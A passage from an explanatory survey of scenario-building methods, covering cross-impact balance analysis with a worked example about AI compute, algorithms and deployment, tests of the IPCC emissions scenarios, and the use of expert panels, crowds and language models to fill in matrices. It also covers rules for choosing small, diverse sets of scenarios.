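| +−+ | 1 | 1 | −1 | ++− |
| +−− | −3 | 3 | −1 | −+− |
| −++ | 3 | −3 | 1 | +−+ |
| −+− | −1 | −1 | 1 | −−+ |
| −−+ | 1 | −3 | −3 | +−− |
| −−− | −3 | −1 | −3 | stays |

Only all-high and all-low are consistent. The other six configurations never reach either one under this rule. They form two cycles of three, because drivers that respond to one another simultaneously keep overshooting. The cycles disappear if only the driver with the largest mismatch changes at each step (tied drivers change together), and ++− then goes straight to all-high. But if compute reacts fastest, followed by algorithms, then compute falls first from ++−, algorithms fall next, and the result is all-low. The share of starting points that lead to a configuration is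 therefore a poor measure of its likelihood, because it depends on a rule about how fast drivers react, which is not part of the scores.

The all-low configuration also depends on the assumption that the scores for low sources mirror those for high ones. Weimer-Jehle proves that under this assumption, the opposite of every consistent configuration is consistent too. The assumption may be wrong, since a shortage of chips can also spur researchers to save compute. If low compute had no effect on algorithms, instead of a strongly negative one, the total for high algorithms would rise from −1 to 1. All-low would then fail, leaving all-high as the only consistent configuration. An analyst who fills in half the matrix and mirrors the rest may therefore create the all-low scenario without noticing.

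### Changing one judgement

Suppose now that stronger AI alarms governments, which respond by restricting its use. The score from algorithms to deployment changes from +2 to −2, and the other five stay as they are. None of the eight configurations is consistent any more. Succession from all-high runs

+++ → ++− → −+− → −−− → −−+ → +−+ → +++

This cycle can be read as boom and bust. Governments restrict strong AI, so deployment falls, and with it the revenue that paid for compute. Without compute, algorithms stop improving. AI then seems less threatening, so governments relax the rules. Deployment recovers, followed by compute and then algorithms, and the cycle repeats. The two remaining configurations, +−− and −++, alternate, but only because all three drivers switch at once. If compute reacts first, both lead into the longer cycle. That cycle is the same under either rule because only one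 driver switches at each step.

Succession has no unit of time, so each of the six arrows might represent a month or a decade. Weimer-Jehle's book on the method covers succession only briefly, in an appendix. The cycle is still useful to a scenario writer because it shows that, on these judgements, no combination of the three drivers can last, and it suggests what would change first.

A single cell has this much effect because each driver receives one score of size 2 and one of size 1, and the 2 always outweighs the 1. In the original matrix, compute follows deployment, algorithms follow compute, and deployment follows algorithms, so all three must be in the same state. After the change, deployment must be in the opposite state to algorithms. Compute must still match deployment and algorithms must still match compute, so no scenario can meet all three conditions.

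The same reasoning shows which judgements don't affect the result. An expert could set any of the three scores of size 1 to zero, or reverse its sign, and the list of consistent configurations would stay the same in both versions. The decisive score, from algorithms to deployment, has a threshold. Lowering it from +2 to −1 leaves both consistent configurations in place, because the high and low states of deployment tie at −1, but lowering it to −2 removes both. Anyone who publishes a CIB result should therefore change each score in turn and report which changes alter the list. In this example, the test would show that the result depends on whether alarm at strong systems will outweigh demand for them, and on how strongly compute influences algorithms. If the score from compute to algorithms fell from +2 to 0, no configuration would be consistent, even without any restrictions.

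### Testing the IPCC's emissions scenarios

The best-known use of CIB to test existing scenarios was on those in the IPCC's 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Six modelling teams turned four storylines (A1, A2, B1 and B2) into 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC presented all 40 as equally valid and gave them no probabilities.

The storylines came from the two-axis method. As Lloyd and Schweizer recount, one axis ran from globalization to regional protectionism and the other from conventional economic growth to sustainable development. The writers then decided which trends in population, income, energy use, carbon intensity, fossil fuel supply and land use suited each quadrant. In A2, for instance, the retreat from globalization slows economic growth, the population becomes large, and cheap fossil fuels keep carbon emissions high. Those links are plausible, but the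 writers chose them in discussion and left many of their assumptions unstated. Joseph Alcamo, who originated the practice of pairing storylines with simulations, conceded that such storylines are difficult or impossible to reproduce.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, split the IPCC's four storylines into separate factors and states and scored the influences between them. They then calculated an inconsistency score for every possible combination, including those the IPCC had never considered, and compared the official storylines with the rest. The four varied widely in consistency. The IPCC's set also contained too few scenarios in which the world economy develops in a highly carbon-intensive way.

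The test grew out of Vanessa Schweizer's doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, she describes what happened when she changed the judgements. Some very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that could exceed anything in the IPCC's set, had no inconsistencies and remained consistent under most changes. The A1T scenarios, which combine rapid growth with mainly non-fossil energy and have the lowest carbon dioxide emissions of the set, were much more sensitive. They became much more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy influenced the energy system more strongly. She concluded that scenario builders should treat energy and emissions policy as factors in their own right.

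The difference between these two results is more informative than the ranking. Because the poor score depends on a few judgements about policy, it is mainly a reason to re-examine them. The good score is harder to dismiss, since it survives most changes to the judgements, and a group working by intuition had largely overlooked the futures that received it. Schweizer attributes such gaps to overconfidence, the tendency to think extreme outcomes less likely than they are, and notes that emissions in the 2000s were tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered. That supports the method, but only modestly, because growth in emissions slowed in the following decade.

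Schweizer interprets the inconsistent scenarios, those with poor scores, as unstable or transitional, so the world might pass through them but would not stay there for long. If that is right, the IPCC was wrong to treat its storylines as equally plausible long-term trends, but a storyline with a poor score could still describe what happens over a decade.

Schweizer and Brian O'Neill later used CIB to help prepare the next generation of climate scenarios. They had 13 factors with three states each, so the matrix needed 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 scores, twice as many as a consistency matrix of the same size. Specialists in different fields each scored part of the matrix. The two researchers then evaluated all 3^13 (about 1.6 million) configurations and examined the 1,000 most consistent. According to Lloyd and Schweizer, the quality of governance, which includes political stability and the control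 of corruption, was surprisingly important to how well societies could adapt to a changing climate. Most of the experts had never included it in their own models. Schweizer co-authored all these studies, so the case for CIB in climate research rests largely on the work of one of its advocates.

### Shocks, periods and scales

An ordinary CIB matrix describes a single period with no outside interference. One way Weimer-Jehle adds interference is through intervention analysis. The analyst fixes the state of one factor and looks for configurations in which all the others are consistent with it. With the original matrix for the three drivers, a law that keeps deployment low leaves all-low as the only consistent configuration, and a guarantee of high deployment leaves only all-high. The version with restrictions had no consistent configuration, but fixing deployment at either level produces exactly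 one.

The other kind of disturbance is a wildcard, an unlikely event that adds its own scores to the matrix. Weimer-Jehle tests the effect of a global economic crisis on Somewhereland. For the three drivers, a comparable wildcard might be a collapse in investment that counts against high compute. All-high has a margin of three points on compute, so a shock of −3, the lowest score on the usual scale, produces a tie and all-high stays consistent. A shock of −4 would leave all-low as the only consistent scenario. Whether an AI boom survives a crash therefore depends on how the analyst rates the crash against the revenue from deployment, and both ratings are best settled before looking at the result.

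Analysing several periods requires several matrices, or at least some cells that change between periods. Suppose the original matrix applies until 2028 and the version with restrictions applies afterwards. All-high is consistent in the first period, but in the second it is the starting point of the bust. Data centres and customers don't disappear immediately, though, so the analyst might also count each driver's earlier state as a source. If that state adds 2 points in favour of staying the same, a world that was at all-high in 2028 has all-high as its only consistent configuration in the second period, and a world that was at all-low has only all-low. The restrictions then make no difference. Some inertia is surely realistic, but the number of points chosen for it can determine the result.

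Combining geographical scales in one matrix can produce too many configurations to check. A world matrix and a country matrix with 13 three-state factors each have about 1.6 million configurations apiece, but a single matrix combining them would have 3^26, or about 2.5 trillion. Lloyd and Schweizer put the practical limit for checking every configuration at about 10 billion. A German study of obesity with 43 two-state factors had 8.8 trillion configurations and had to rely on a random sample. Schweizer and Kurniawan, in *Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors*, modify CIB so that analysts can link matrices for different scales.

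The simplest link runs in one direction, from the global matrix to the national one. The analyst finds the consistent global configurations, then feeds each into the national matrix as a fixed set of influences. For AI, this would suit a small country, whose deployment rules hardly affect the global chip supply, but not the United States, where a change in deployment could alter global compute and so undermine the global configuration the analyst had assumed.

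Energy researchers also use CIB to prepare for quantitative modelling. Song, Zhang and Lu propose using it to screen assumptions before running a model, because a model can produce coherent numbers even when its assumptions about politics and society contradict one another (*Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*).

### What the sums assume

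Adding up the scores assumes that one factor's influence doesn't depend on the state of another. Weimer-Jehle proves that a CIB matrix can still represent any system with a finite number of states if the analyst can add auxiliary factors. Sometimes addition is enough without them. In the earlier compute budget, for example, slowing growth leaves enough compute for accelerating research or economy-wide deployment, but not both. In CIB, accelerating research could receive +2 from fast compute growth or −1 from slowing growth, plus +2 from narrow deployment or −1 from economy-wide deployment. With either obstacle alone, the total is +1, so research can still accelerate. With both, the total is −2, which rules out the combination.

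Other cases do need auxiliary factors. For example, two countries might each choose one of two technical standards for AI services, with high deployment if they choose the same one and low deployment if they don't. No set of scores can express this. The totals for the two matching cases add up to the same sum as the totals for the two differing cases, because both sums contain the same four scores, so the matching totals can't both be positive while the differing totals are both negative. Two extra factors would solve the problem, one for "both use the first standard" and one for "both use the second". Another solution, which Weimer-Jehle demonstrates for influences that depend on context, is to use a separate matrix for each state of the factor that changes the influence.

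The proof therefore removes the objection in principle, but in practice someone must first notice that two influences interact. Pairwise exclusion has the same weakness.

The numbers on the scale are also open to question. Weimer-Jehle shows that multiplying all the scores for one target factor by the same positive number doesn't change the result, so the scale could end at 3 or at 30. The ratios between scores do matter, and experts can usually say that one influence is stronger than another but seldom that it is exactly twice as strong. Suppose two weak influences oppose one strong influence. With scores of 1 and 2 they tie, with 1 and 3 the strong influence wins, and with 2 and 3 the weak ones win together. All three codings respect the experts' ranking, so an analyst can run the matrix with each and keep the configurations that are consistent under all three. In the three-driver example,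 the same configurations remain consistent each time because each driver receives just one strong and one weak score, but this may not hold in a matrix with a dozen influences on every factor.

A harder problem for AI is that experts learn how factors affect one another from the past. Lloyd and Schweizer answer the worry that CIB merely extends old trends by arguing that a search through all the configurations turns up unexpected combinations, as it did with governance. This is true of combinations, but the influences themselves stay fixed throughout the search. An expert who has watched each improvement in AI bring in more customers will enter +2 for the influence of algorithms on deployment, and no search through that matrix will produce a world in which the influence is negative. To explore such a world, someone has to propose a score of −2 and run the analysis again.

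The consistency rule also favours conditions that can last. This suits climate scenarios, which describe trends over many decades, better than AI scenarios, many of which cover only a few years of rapid change. A laboratory might have far better algorithms for 18 months before its customers, its suppliers or the law adapted. In the original matrix this situation is −+−, which is inconsistent, yet those months could be the ones a government most needs to plan for. If the inconsistency is small, a scenario builder can keep such a configuration, mark it as transitional, and state in the storyline which factor will change first and roughly when.

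## Who fills in the matrix: experts, crowds and language models

Every score in a cross-impact matrix and every cross in a consistency matrix is somebody's judgement. The calculations that follow are exact, so the same entries always produce the same scenarios, but it is much less certain that two groups would make the same entries. This matters more now that crowds recruited online and language models have started to do work that used to require a group of experts.

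### Collecting the judgements

In a workshop, a group discusses each cell until it agrees on an entry. The discussion exposes vague definitions, but Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, complain that majorities or dominant individuals can settle the outcome and that dissent is rarely written down. With a questionnaire, experts answer alone, so no one can sway them, but they also can't correct one another. The Delphi method is a compromise in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. A modeller can also skip the experts and take the strength of each influence from published studies.

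The standard question in cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis is awkward to answer many times over. *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* (Stankov, Useche and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from work on health in Latin American cities: if all you know is that car use is high, does its direct influence suggest that physical activity is low, or that it is not low? The expert picks a score from −2 to +2 and goes on to the next cell.

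To make this less tiring, Stankov and colleagues had an interviewer first ask whether one factor directly influenced the other. If not, every cell for that pair got a zero. If so, the expert chose from a small set of graphs, and that choice filled all the cells. The interviewer then described the chosen graph in words, so that the expert could change it if it sounded wrong. The graphs also make experts less likely to mirror their scores, for example by scoring low car use as the exact opposite of high car use without considering whether that is right. Mirroring kept the all-low scenario consistent in the earlier matrix for compute, algorithms and deployment.

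With N factors of s states each, a CIB matrix has N(N − 1)s² cells. Doubling the number of factors roughly quadruples the work, and going from two states to three multiplies it by 2.25:

| Factors | States each | Ordered pairs of factors | Cells | Hours at one minute per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 42 | 168 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 2 | 110 | 440 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 3 | 210 | 1,890 | 31.5 |
| 36 | 2 | 1,260 | 5,040 | 84 |

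*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that AI developers use cross-impact analysis before decisions such as releasing a new model, but warns that collecting and analysing opinions for it can take several months.

### What an average can hide

When experts answer separately, researchers usually combine their scores by taking the mean or the median. Suppose that 14 people judge how stronger algorithms affect the deployment of AI. Seven enter +2 because they expect better products to bring in customers, and the other seven enter −2 because they expect alarmed governments to restrict use. Both the mean and the median are 0, so the matrix shows no influence of algorithms on deployment, although all 14 experts think there is one.

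In the three-driver matrix, the pessimists' score of −2 left only the cycle of boom and bust, while the optimists' +2 gave two consistent scenarios. Averaging the scores to 0 gives the same two scenarios as +2, so the pessimists' cycle disappears. When experts are split like this, an analyst should run the matrix once for each camp. Workshops that produce a consensus score can hide the same split, which is then harder to recover because there are no individual answers.

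### Fourteen experts from X

In *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026) looked for a faster way to find experts on the adoption of renewable energy. They took 36 factors from 81 published articles, along with statistical estimates of how strongly the factors influence one another, and used these to select seven. They then posted a questionnaire link on the social media platform X. Within two weeks, 31 people had qualified as experts based on their answers about their experience, and 14 of them finished the questionnaire. Each factor could be low or high, and the researchers entered the median answer in each of the matrix's 168 cells.

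Only two scenarios were fully consistent, one with all seven factors high and the other with all seven low. This is because, in the printed matrix, no high state hinders another factor's high state and no low state promotes one. Any matrix with that pattern makes both scenarios consistent, whatever the size of the scores. A second crowd would therefore get the same two scenarios if it agreed on the direction of each influence, which seems likely for factors such as awareness, ease of use and social influence. The result is fairly reproducible but not very informative.

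The selection of factors probably mattered more than the crowd. Perceived risk, an obvious possible barrier to adoption, was among the 36 but narrowly missed both cut-offs. The selection also depended on the team's rule of keeping the highest estimate when articles disagreed about the same influence. In an example from Robyn Thompson's doctoral thesis, *A methodology for consistent scenario construction through novel crowdsourcing* (2026), six papers estimated how satisfaction affects the intention to adopt. Their figures ran from 0.119 to 0.787, with a median of 0.32, and the team put 0.787 into the matrix. This rule favours widely studied influences, since each new paper is another chance of a high estimate.

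Thompson and colleagues wanted at least three scenarios, so they relaxed the consistency rule and accepted a third in which awareness, perceived cost value and environmental awareness are high and the other four factors are low. They consider this mixture more realistic than the two extremes. But according to their matrix, four of the seven factors are in the wrong state: performance expectancy, social influence and facilitating conditions should be high, and awareness should be low. If the mixed scenario is the more realistic one, the matrix probably lacks an influence that would keep it stable.

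The study does not report how far the 14 respondents agreed, though it could have measured this from their 14 separate answers per cell. For example, an analyst could split the respondents at random into two groups of seven, build a matrix from each group's answers, and compare the resulting scenarios.

### Claude's arguments, human decisions

A language model can draft assessments for a consistency matrix, which researchers then review. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) develops scenarios for human technology a thousand years from now, to suggest what signs of alien technology astronomers might look for. The researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude to give short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair of states. Each pair was rated from 0 (not consistent) to 3 (highly consistent). The researchers reviewed each assessment,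 corrected it where necessary and made the final decision.

Their first table covered the economy, politics and society. They rejected eight of its 20 pairs, including rule by one person in a society without hierarchy, which left three of the 16 configurations. The second table described technology with five factors. They rejected 50 of its 113 pairs, which left 11 of the 360 configurations.

The researchers kept pairs rated 2 or 3 in the first table, but only pairs rated 3 in the second. Moderately consistent pairs of technologies in the second table therefore counted as contradictions, which is a harsh standard for a period of a thousand years. If they had kept the 2s there too, the second list could have been much longer. The cut-off can matter as much as the ratings, whether the ratings come from a person or a model.

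Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that Claude saved them significant time but made some erroneous assessments. They don't say how many, though a count would have been useful because humans checked Claude's assessments of all 133 pairs. It would still have understated the disagreement, since people may accept a rating they would not have chosen themselves if they have just read a fluent argument for it. A better test would have the researchers rate a sample of pairs before they see what Claude wrote.

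### Five experts in one model

Ross and Ross gave the model the whole job. They had Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google language model, play five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050. The experts' fields were policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each and scored all 1,890 cells from −3 to +3. For each item, every expert had to take a position and give reasons. The instructions told them to be critical and not to converge too quickly, but they had to end with one agreed score. (Later panels, also simulated, chose one pathway and turned it into numbers for energy models.)

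Each score also came with a confidence code from 1 to 5. The analysis then drew scores at random around the agreed values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least. Human panels could usefully copy this, since it distinguishes a doubtful +2 from a firm one. An outsider can look up the stated reason for any score in the transcripts, which contain more than 250,000 words. Ross and Ross say the procedure takes days instead of months.

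An obvious worry is that five characters played by one model are not five independent experts. A panel is useful because its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel. If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With five judges and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The figure of 0.8 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for simulated panels. But all five characters draw on the same training, and each reads what the others have said before the panel settles on a score, so a high correlation is a reasonable guess.

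Ross and Ross do not address this objection directly. Their closest reply is to suggest a "council-of-AIs", in which a different model would play each expert. They could also point out that the model is instructed to dissent, and that human panels are small, hand-picked and prone to groupthink. The comparison with humans is fair, since energy experts read the same reports and attend the same conferences. The instruction to dissent helps less, because the objections it produces may catch careless mistakes, but an assumption shared by all five roles will go unchallenged. Using different models would be better, although they are trained on much of the same text.

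Two later studies reuse the matrix and test how robust it is. In *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) find five consistent scenarios in it, but these amount to three because two pairs differ in just one factor. In the three, Germany stays locked into fossil fuels, reaches an intermediate state, or comes into line with net zero. They added random errors to the scores 10,000 times and found that their measure of the effort needed to move between two of these scenarios hardly changed. But they held the scenarios fixed, so the test doesn't show whether the same five would still be consistent under the altered scores. They acknowledge that such scenarios reflect one panel's collective judgement and are not empirical estimates.

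Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, instead redrew the scores according to the confidence codes, added random shocks, and followed 500 possible paths. Fourteen paths (2.8 percent) ended in high emissions, compared with almost none in the versions that did not redraw the scores this way. Uncertainty about the scores can therefore produce a future that the central matrix almost rules out, although the shocks may account for part of the effect. The model rated its own confidence, however, so the range of scores tested is only as reliable as those ratings.

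Both studies also treat errors in different cells as independent, which is the favourable case because independent errors partly cancel. With 15 factors, each state's total is the sum of 14 scores. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √14, or about 1.9. If the model's scores are instead all half a point too high for the same state, perhaps because it overestimates the prospects of clean technology, the total is off by 14 × 0.5 = 7. Such a shared bias is the concern with using a single model, and testing with random noise cannot reveal it.

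### Would a second panel get the same scenarios?

The direct test is to have two panels, or two fresh runs of one model, fill in the same matrix separately. Neither Thompson and colleagues nor Ross and Ross report doing this, and a brief search found no other study that had, though one may exist. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* found theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis but no empirical studies of it.

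The section on reliability in Thompson's thesis mainly concerns the software, which reproduced published results when given published data. The thesis also argues that unreliable judgements would be detectable because the CIB program would then find no consistent scenarios. But sensible judgements can also yield none, as in the three-driver matrix with restrictions, whose scores describe a plausible cycle. Mistaken judgements can also yield consistent scenarios. A panel that wrongly believed that all its factors reinforce one another would always get two.

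A good test would compare the surviving scenarios as well as the cells, because small differences between matrices can produce very different lists of scenarios. Suppose a second panel rules out, at random, 5 percent of the pairs that the first panel allowed. With six factors, each scenario contains 15 pairs, so on average 46 percent (0.95^15) of the first panel's scenarios would survive. With ten factors, and so 45 pairs, 10 percent would.

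The test would be easy to run on simulated panels, since Ross and Ross say that parallel runs take little extra effort. Someone could run the workshop 20 times with the factors in a different order each time, repeat it with another company's model, and count how often each scenario survives. If the lists of surviving scenarios varied widely, readers would have little reason to trust any one of them. If the lists matched, the procedure would be repeatable, but every run could still contain the same mistake.

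Finding that out requires people who know the subject, but they don't need to score all 1,890 cells. They could start with the scores that alter the list of scenarios when changed one at a time. In the three-driver matrix, three of the six scores do this.

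## Choosing a few scenarios from many consistent ones

The matrix usually leaves more consistent configurations than readers can use. Johansen cites scenario planner Kees van der Heijden's advice to give decision makers at most four. Even patient readers will struggle with more than about ten. Scenario builders therefore have to drop most of the consistent configurations, and the rule they use to do so can matter as much as the matrix.

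### Why not take the most consistent ones?

Keeping only the configurations with the highest consistency scores tends to produce several versions of the same scenario. Seeve and Vilkkumaa illustrate their method with an imaginary Finnish electricity company. Three of the factors in their example are the type of competitors (four states), the rate at which customers leave (three) and digital technology (three), which gives 36 configurations. Each pair of states has a rating from −3 to 3, and a configuration's score is the average of its three ratings.

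The six best configurations score between 2.33 and 3, but they describe only two basic scenarios. Three describe a quiet market with traditional suppliers and loyal customers, in a base version and two variants that each change a single factor. The other three describe a market with newcomers from other industries and customers who leave readily, also in a base version and two slight variants.

Tietje (2005), in *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, filters out near-copies with a test called local efficiency. Roughly, a configuration passes if no close neighbour scores higher. Of the six electricity configurations, only the top two would pass, one for each market. Tietje also devised a distance indicator for whole sets and a fast selection algorithm, then tried all three methods on a large case study from ETH Zurich and compared the scenarios they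 picked. The results supported one another, which makes the choice look less arbitrary. But all three methods used the same expert ratings, so their agreement is not evidence that the ratings were right.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that a set of scenarios chosen for the distance between them can omit some states altogether, even though the experts thought those states worth listing. Their rule selects the smallest set that includes every state at least once. If several sets qualify, it selects the one whose least consistent scenario has the highest score. The set needs at least one scenario for each state of the largest factor, so the electricity company needs at least four. The rule selects four that all score 2.33, but this leaves out the most consistent configuration, the quiet market in its pure form. Another set of four covers every state and includes that configuration, but two of its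 scenarios score only 2.

In practice, clients have their own preferences about the number and content of scenarios. In 2017 the Finnish National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps essential supplies going in a crisis, used the method with ten factors of four states each. A computer kept the 10,000 most consistent of about a million configurations. Four configurations could have covered all 40 states, but the organization wanted five and had views on what some of them should contain. The project group therefore picked the five by hand from a map that places similar configurations close together. The map reduced 30 dimensions to two, preserving about 31 percent of the variation, and it did not show most of the difference between two of the five chosen configurations.

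### Grouping instead of picking

Planners can also keep all the remaining configurations and sort them into classes. The Norwegian defence group sorted its 12 remaining configurations into six classes. Selecting a subset would have reduced the number less, because at least eight of the 12 are needed to include every state that appears in them. For example, only one configuration contains large-scale military force, and only one contains a business enterprise.

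But a class alone is too vague to plan with. Seizing a coastal town and bombing a pipeline both count as limited attacks, even though they need different defences. Johansen therefore uses the classes to identify which tasks the armed forces must be able to perform, and specific cases within each class to work out how many troops and ships those tasks would take.

Computers can sort larger sets of scenarios. *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) describes a study of stormwater management in Melbourne that generated a very large number of possible transitions and clustered them into a few types. The input scenario affected how often each type emerged, but not which types did. This is a reason not to treat a cluster's size as a probability.

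### Three scenarios from nineteen

To choose scenarios that differ, a planner needs a measure of difference. The simplest is a count:

d(a, b) = the number of factors on which configurations a and b have different states

With three factors the distance runs from 0 to 3. The example with compute, algorithms and deployment left 19 configurations, from which one can pick three in 969 ways. In 12 of these sets, every pair of members is at distance 3. Each compute state then appears exactly once, and so does each state of the other two factors, so these sets also satisfy the coverage rule. (The crosses in the matrix allow three ways of assigning the deployment states to the three compute states, and four ways of assigning the algorithm states.)

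The count can't choose among the 12, although they are not equally useful. One set combines fast compute with accelerating algorithms and economy-wide deployment, slowing compute with steady algorithms and a few sectors, and flat compute with stalled algorithms and restricted deployment. This is just high, medium and low. It hides the possibility that the drivers could part ways, which is a main reason for having three of them. A better choice is:

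| Scenario | Compute | Algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-out | Fast | Steady | Economy-wide |
| Closed doors | Slowing | Accelerating | Restricted |
| Long pause | Flat | Stalled | A few sectors |

A labour ministry would worry about Build-out, where AI spreads widely without any speed-up in research. A competition authority would worry about Closed doors, where AI improves quickly but most people can't use it.

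Two of the 12 sets include a scenario with slowing compute, accelerating algorithms and economy-wide deployment. This scenario passed every pair test even though it requires more chips than would be available. Selecting for distance favours unusual combinations, which are the most likely to contain an overlooked contradiction, so it is worth checking each selected scenario as a whole. One of the two sets is also the only one of the 12 that includes the configuration resembling 2024. A planner who rejects the impossible scenario but wants one in which current conditions continue must therefore accept a set in which at least two scenarios are closer together.

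Counting the factors on which two scenarios differ treats all factors as equally important, and it puts fast compute as far from slowing compute as from flat. Analysts can change this by weighting the factors or by counting steps along a scale. They should also watch for overlapping factors. If they split deployment into "use by firms" and "use by government", two scenarios that differed in deployment would often be two units apart instead of one, and deployment would dominate the selection.

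### Far apart, and relevant to what?

In larger fields there may be no set whose members differ on everything. Maximizing the average distance can then produce near-duplicates. Suppose a planner picks two booms that differ only in algorithms, plus a slump that differs from both on all three factors. The distances are 1, 3 and 3, with an average of 2.33. A set in which every pair differs on two factors averages only 2, though it has less repetition. Carlsen, in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, is concerned with sets unbalanced in this way, which mix extreme and conservative scenarios arbitrarily, and with sets that stay close to business as usual. Existing climate storylines, when tested after the fact, were less diverse than they could have been.

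Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, use a measure that guards against near-duplicates:

diversity = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × average distance

With w = 0.5, the set containing the two booms and the slump scores 1.67 and the more even set scores 2. The order reverses once w exceeds 0.75.

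They combined this measure with vulnerability, meaning the conditions under which a proposed policy performs badly. They applied the method to planning climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, where computer models can generate far more scenarios than planners can study. They added the criteria one at a time, so they could see how each changed the selection. This makes the choice transparent, but it doesn't show whether the method led to better dams.

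Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, come closer to measuring the benefit. They used a standard invented problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake. They simulated a large number of futures, kept those in which every outcome was in the worse half of its range, and chose the most diverse few. They then searched for good policies under each chosen future. These policies held up better across many futures than policies designed for a single reference case, and offered a wider range of trade-offs. Some of that gain may come from using several futures instead of one.

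Filtering for relevance before looking for diversity limits how varied the chosen scenarios can be. Suppose a labour ministry's retraining plan fails only if AI spreads through the whole economy. Six of the 19 configurations have economy-wide deployment, and any three of those six include two with the same compute state. Choosing only from these, the ministry would see several ways for its plan to fail and none in which it works. This would help it repair the plan but give it a misleading picture of the future.

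The choice of scenarios also depends on whether one measures the distance between their causes or between their results. Guivarch and colleagues report that high carbon emissions can accompany either high or low growth in income per person. A finance ministry would consider two such futures far apart, but an agency that cares only about emissions could treat them as one.

### One scenario for every ending

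*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) leaves much less to choose. Its program starts from a description of the present, a list of possible events, and a limit on the number of events. The analyst names the drivers that matter, and the program returns one scenario for each final combination of their states that it can reach. Each scenario must obey fixed rules, such as that an oil embargo requires a united cartel. Each actor's actions must make sense given its aims or what others have done, and the ending must differ from what the organization expects. Each scenario is a sequence of events, so it shows how the world gets from the present to the final combination.

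In one test, the researchers used a database of news events to describe relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 combinations of war and peace. With at most five events, the program produced eight scenarios, which together put five of the pairs at war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each appears at the end of a scenario. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time. However, anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have named some hostile pairs, and the researchers presumably wrote the rules knowing which wars had happened. Fixing the rules now and comparing the scenarios with later events would be a more convincing test.

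The other test, on shipping, was easier to pass. For each of four routes, the program found three outcomes, such as the route closed, the ships diverted, or both. These are all the possible answers to two yes-or-no questions except "neither", so the Suez set was almost certain to include the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It did not include the halts in production that followed in January 2024.

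Polyscene does not rank scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage. It also excludes the expected ending, which a planner may want as a baseline. Each ending has only one story, so the reader sees one way a war could start, although it could start in several.

### With or without odds

None of these rules selects for likelihood, so a set chosen for drama or relevance may consist entirely of unlikely scenarios. Even if all 19 AI configurations were equally likely, the chance that one of the three chosen would happen is only 3/19, or 16 percent. Twelve of the 16 dropped configurations differ from a chosen one in a single factor, so some preparations for the chosen scenarios would still apply. The other four differ from every chosen one in at least two factors. One of these four is a plausible world with fast compute, accelerating algorithms and AI use in only a few sectors.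 Publishing the full list beside the selection would at least let readers notice this omission.

Many planners still refuse to attach probabilities to scenarios. Guivarch and colleagues define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or decision makers can't agree on, how the main forces interact, how probable different values are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. Any probability given under those conditions would be largely invented. Seeve and Vilkkumaa add that asking for probabilities tends to pull a group back towards business as usual. Johansen also argues that methods relying on visible trends fail for events that are extremely unlikely and potentially disastrous.

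Maier (2016) favours judging plans by their robustness, or how little their performance suffers when conditions change. One such test, which Eker and Kwakkel also use, is maximum regret, the most a plan could lose compared with the best plan for whichever scenario occurs. Suppose a large retraining programme costs 40 in every scenario, while a small one costs nothing unless AI spreads through the economy, when it leads to losses of 100. The large programme's maximum regret is 40 and the small one's is 60, so a ministry using this test would choose the large one. Without an economy-wide scenario in the set, the small programme would have no regret and the ministry would choose it instead. The choice of scenarios can therefore affect the decision as a probability estimate would, but nobody has to defend a number.

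If officials consider odds, the same decision depends only on whether the chance of economy-wide deployment exceeds 40 percent, because above that level the large programme is cheaper on average. Officials who could never agree on an exact figure may well agree on whether it is above or below 40 percent. Seeve and Vilkkumaa concede that strategic choices require some judgement of relative likelihood, though their method offers no way to make one. They suggest deriving it from the consistency ratings, but say that the theory for this is still missing.

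The sceptics are right that the chosen scenarios shouldn't be given probabilities. Three configurations out of 19 don't exhaust the possibilities, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100 percent, and readers who see "30, 50 and 20 percent" will forget the other 16. Probabilities make more sense for a single state, such as economy-wide deployment by a given year, or for classes of scenarios that together cover all the possibilities. It also seems wise to estimate them after choosing the scenarios, so that an unlikely but dangerous one isn't dropped before anyone has considered it.

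## Morphological methods applied to AI futures

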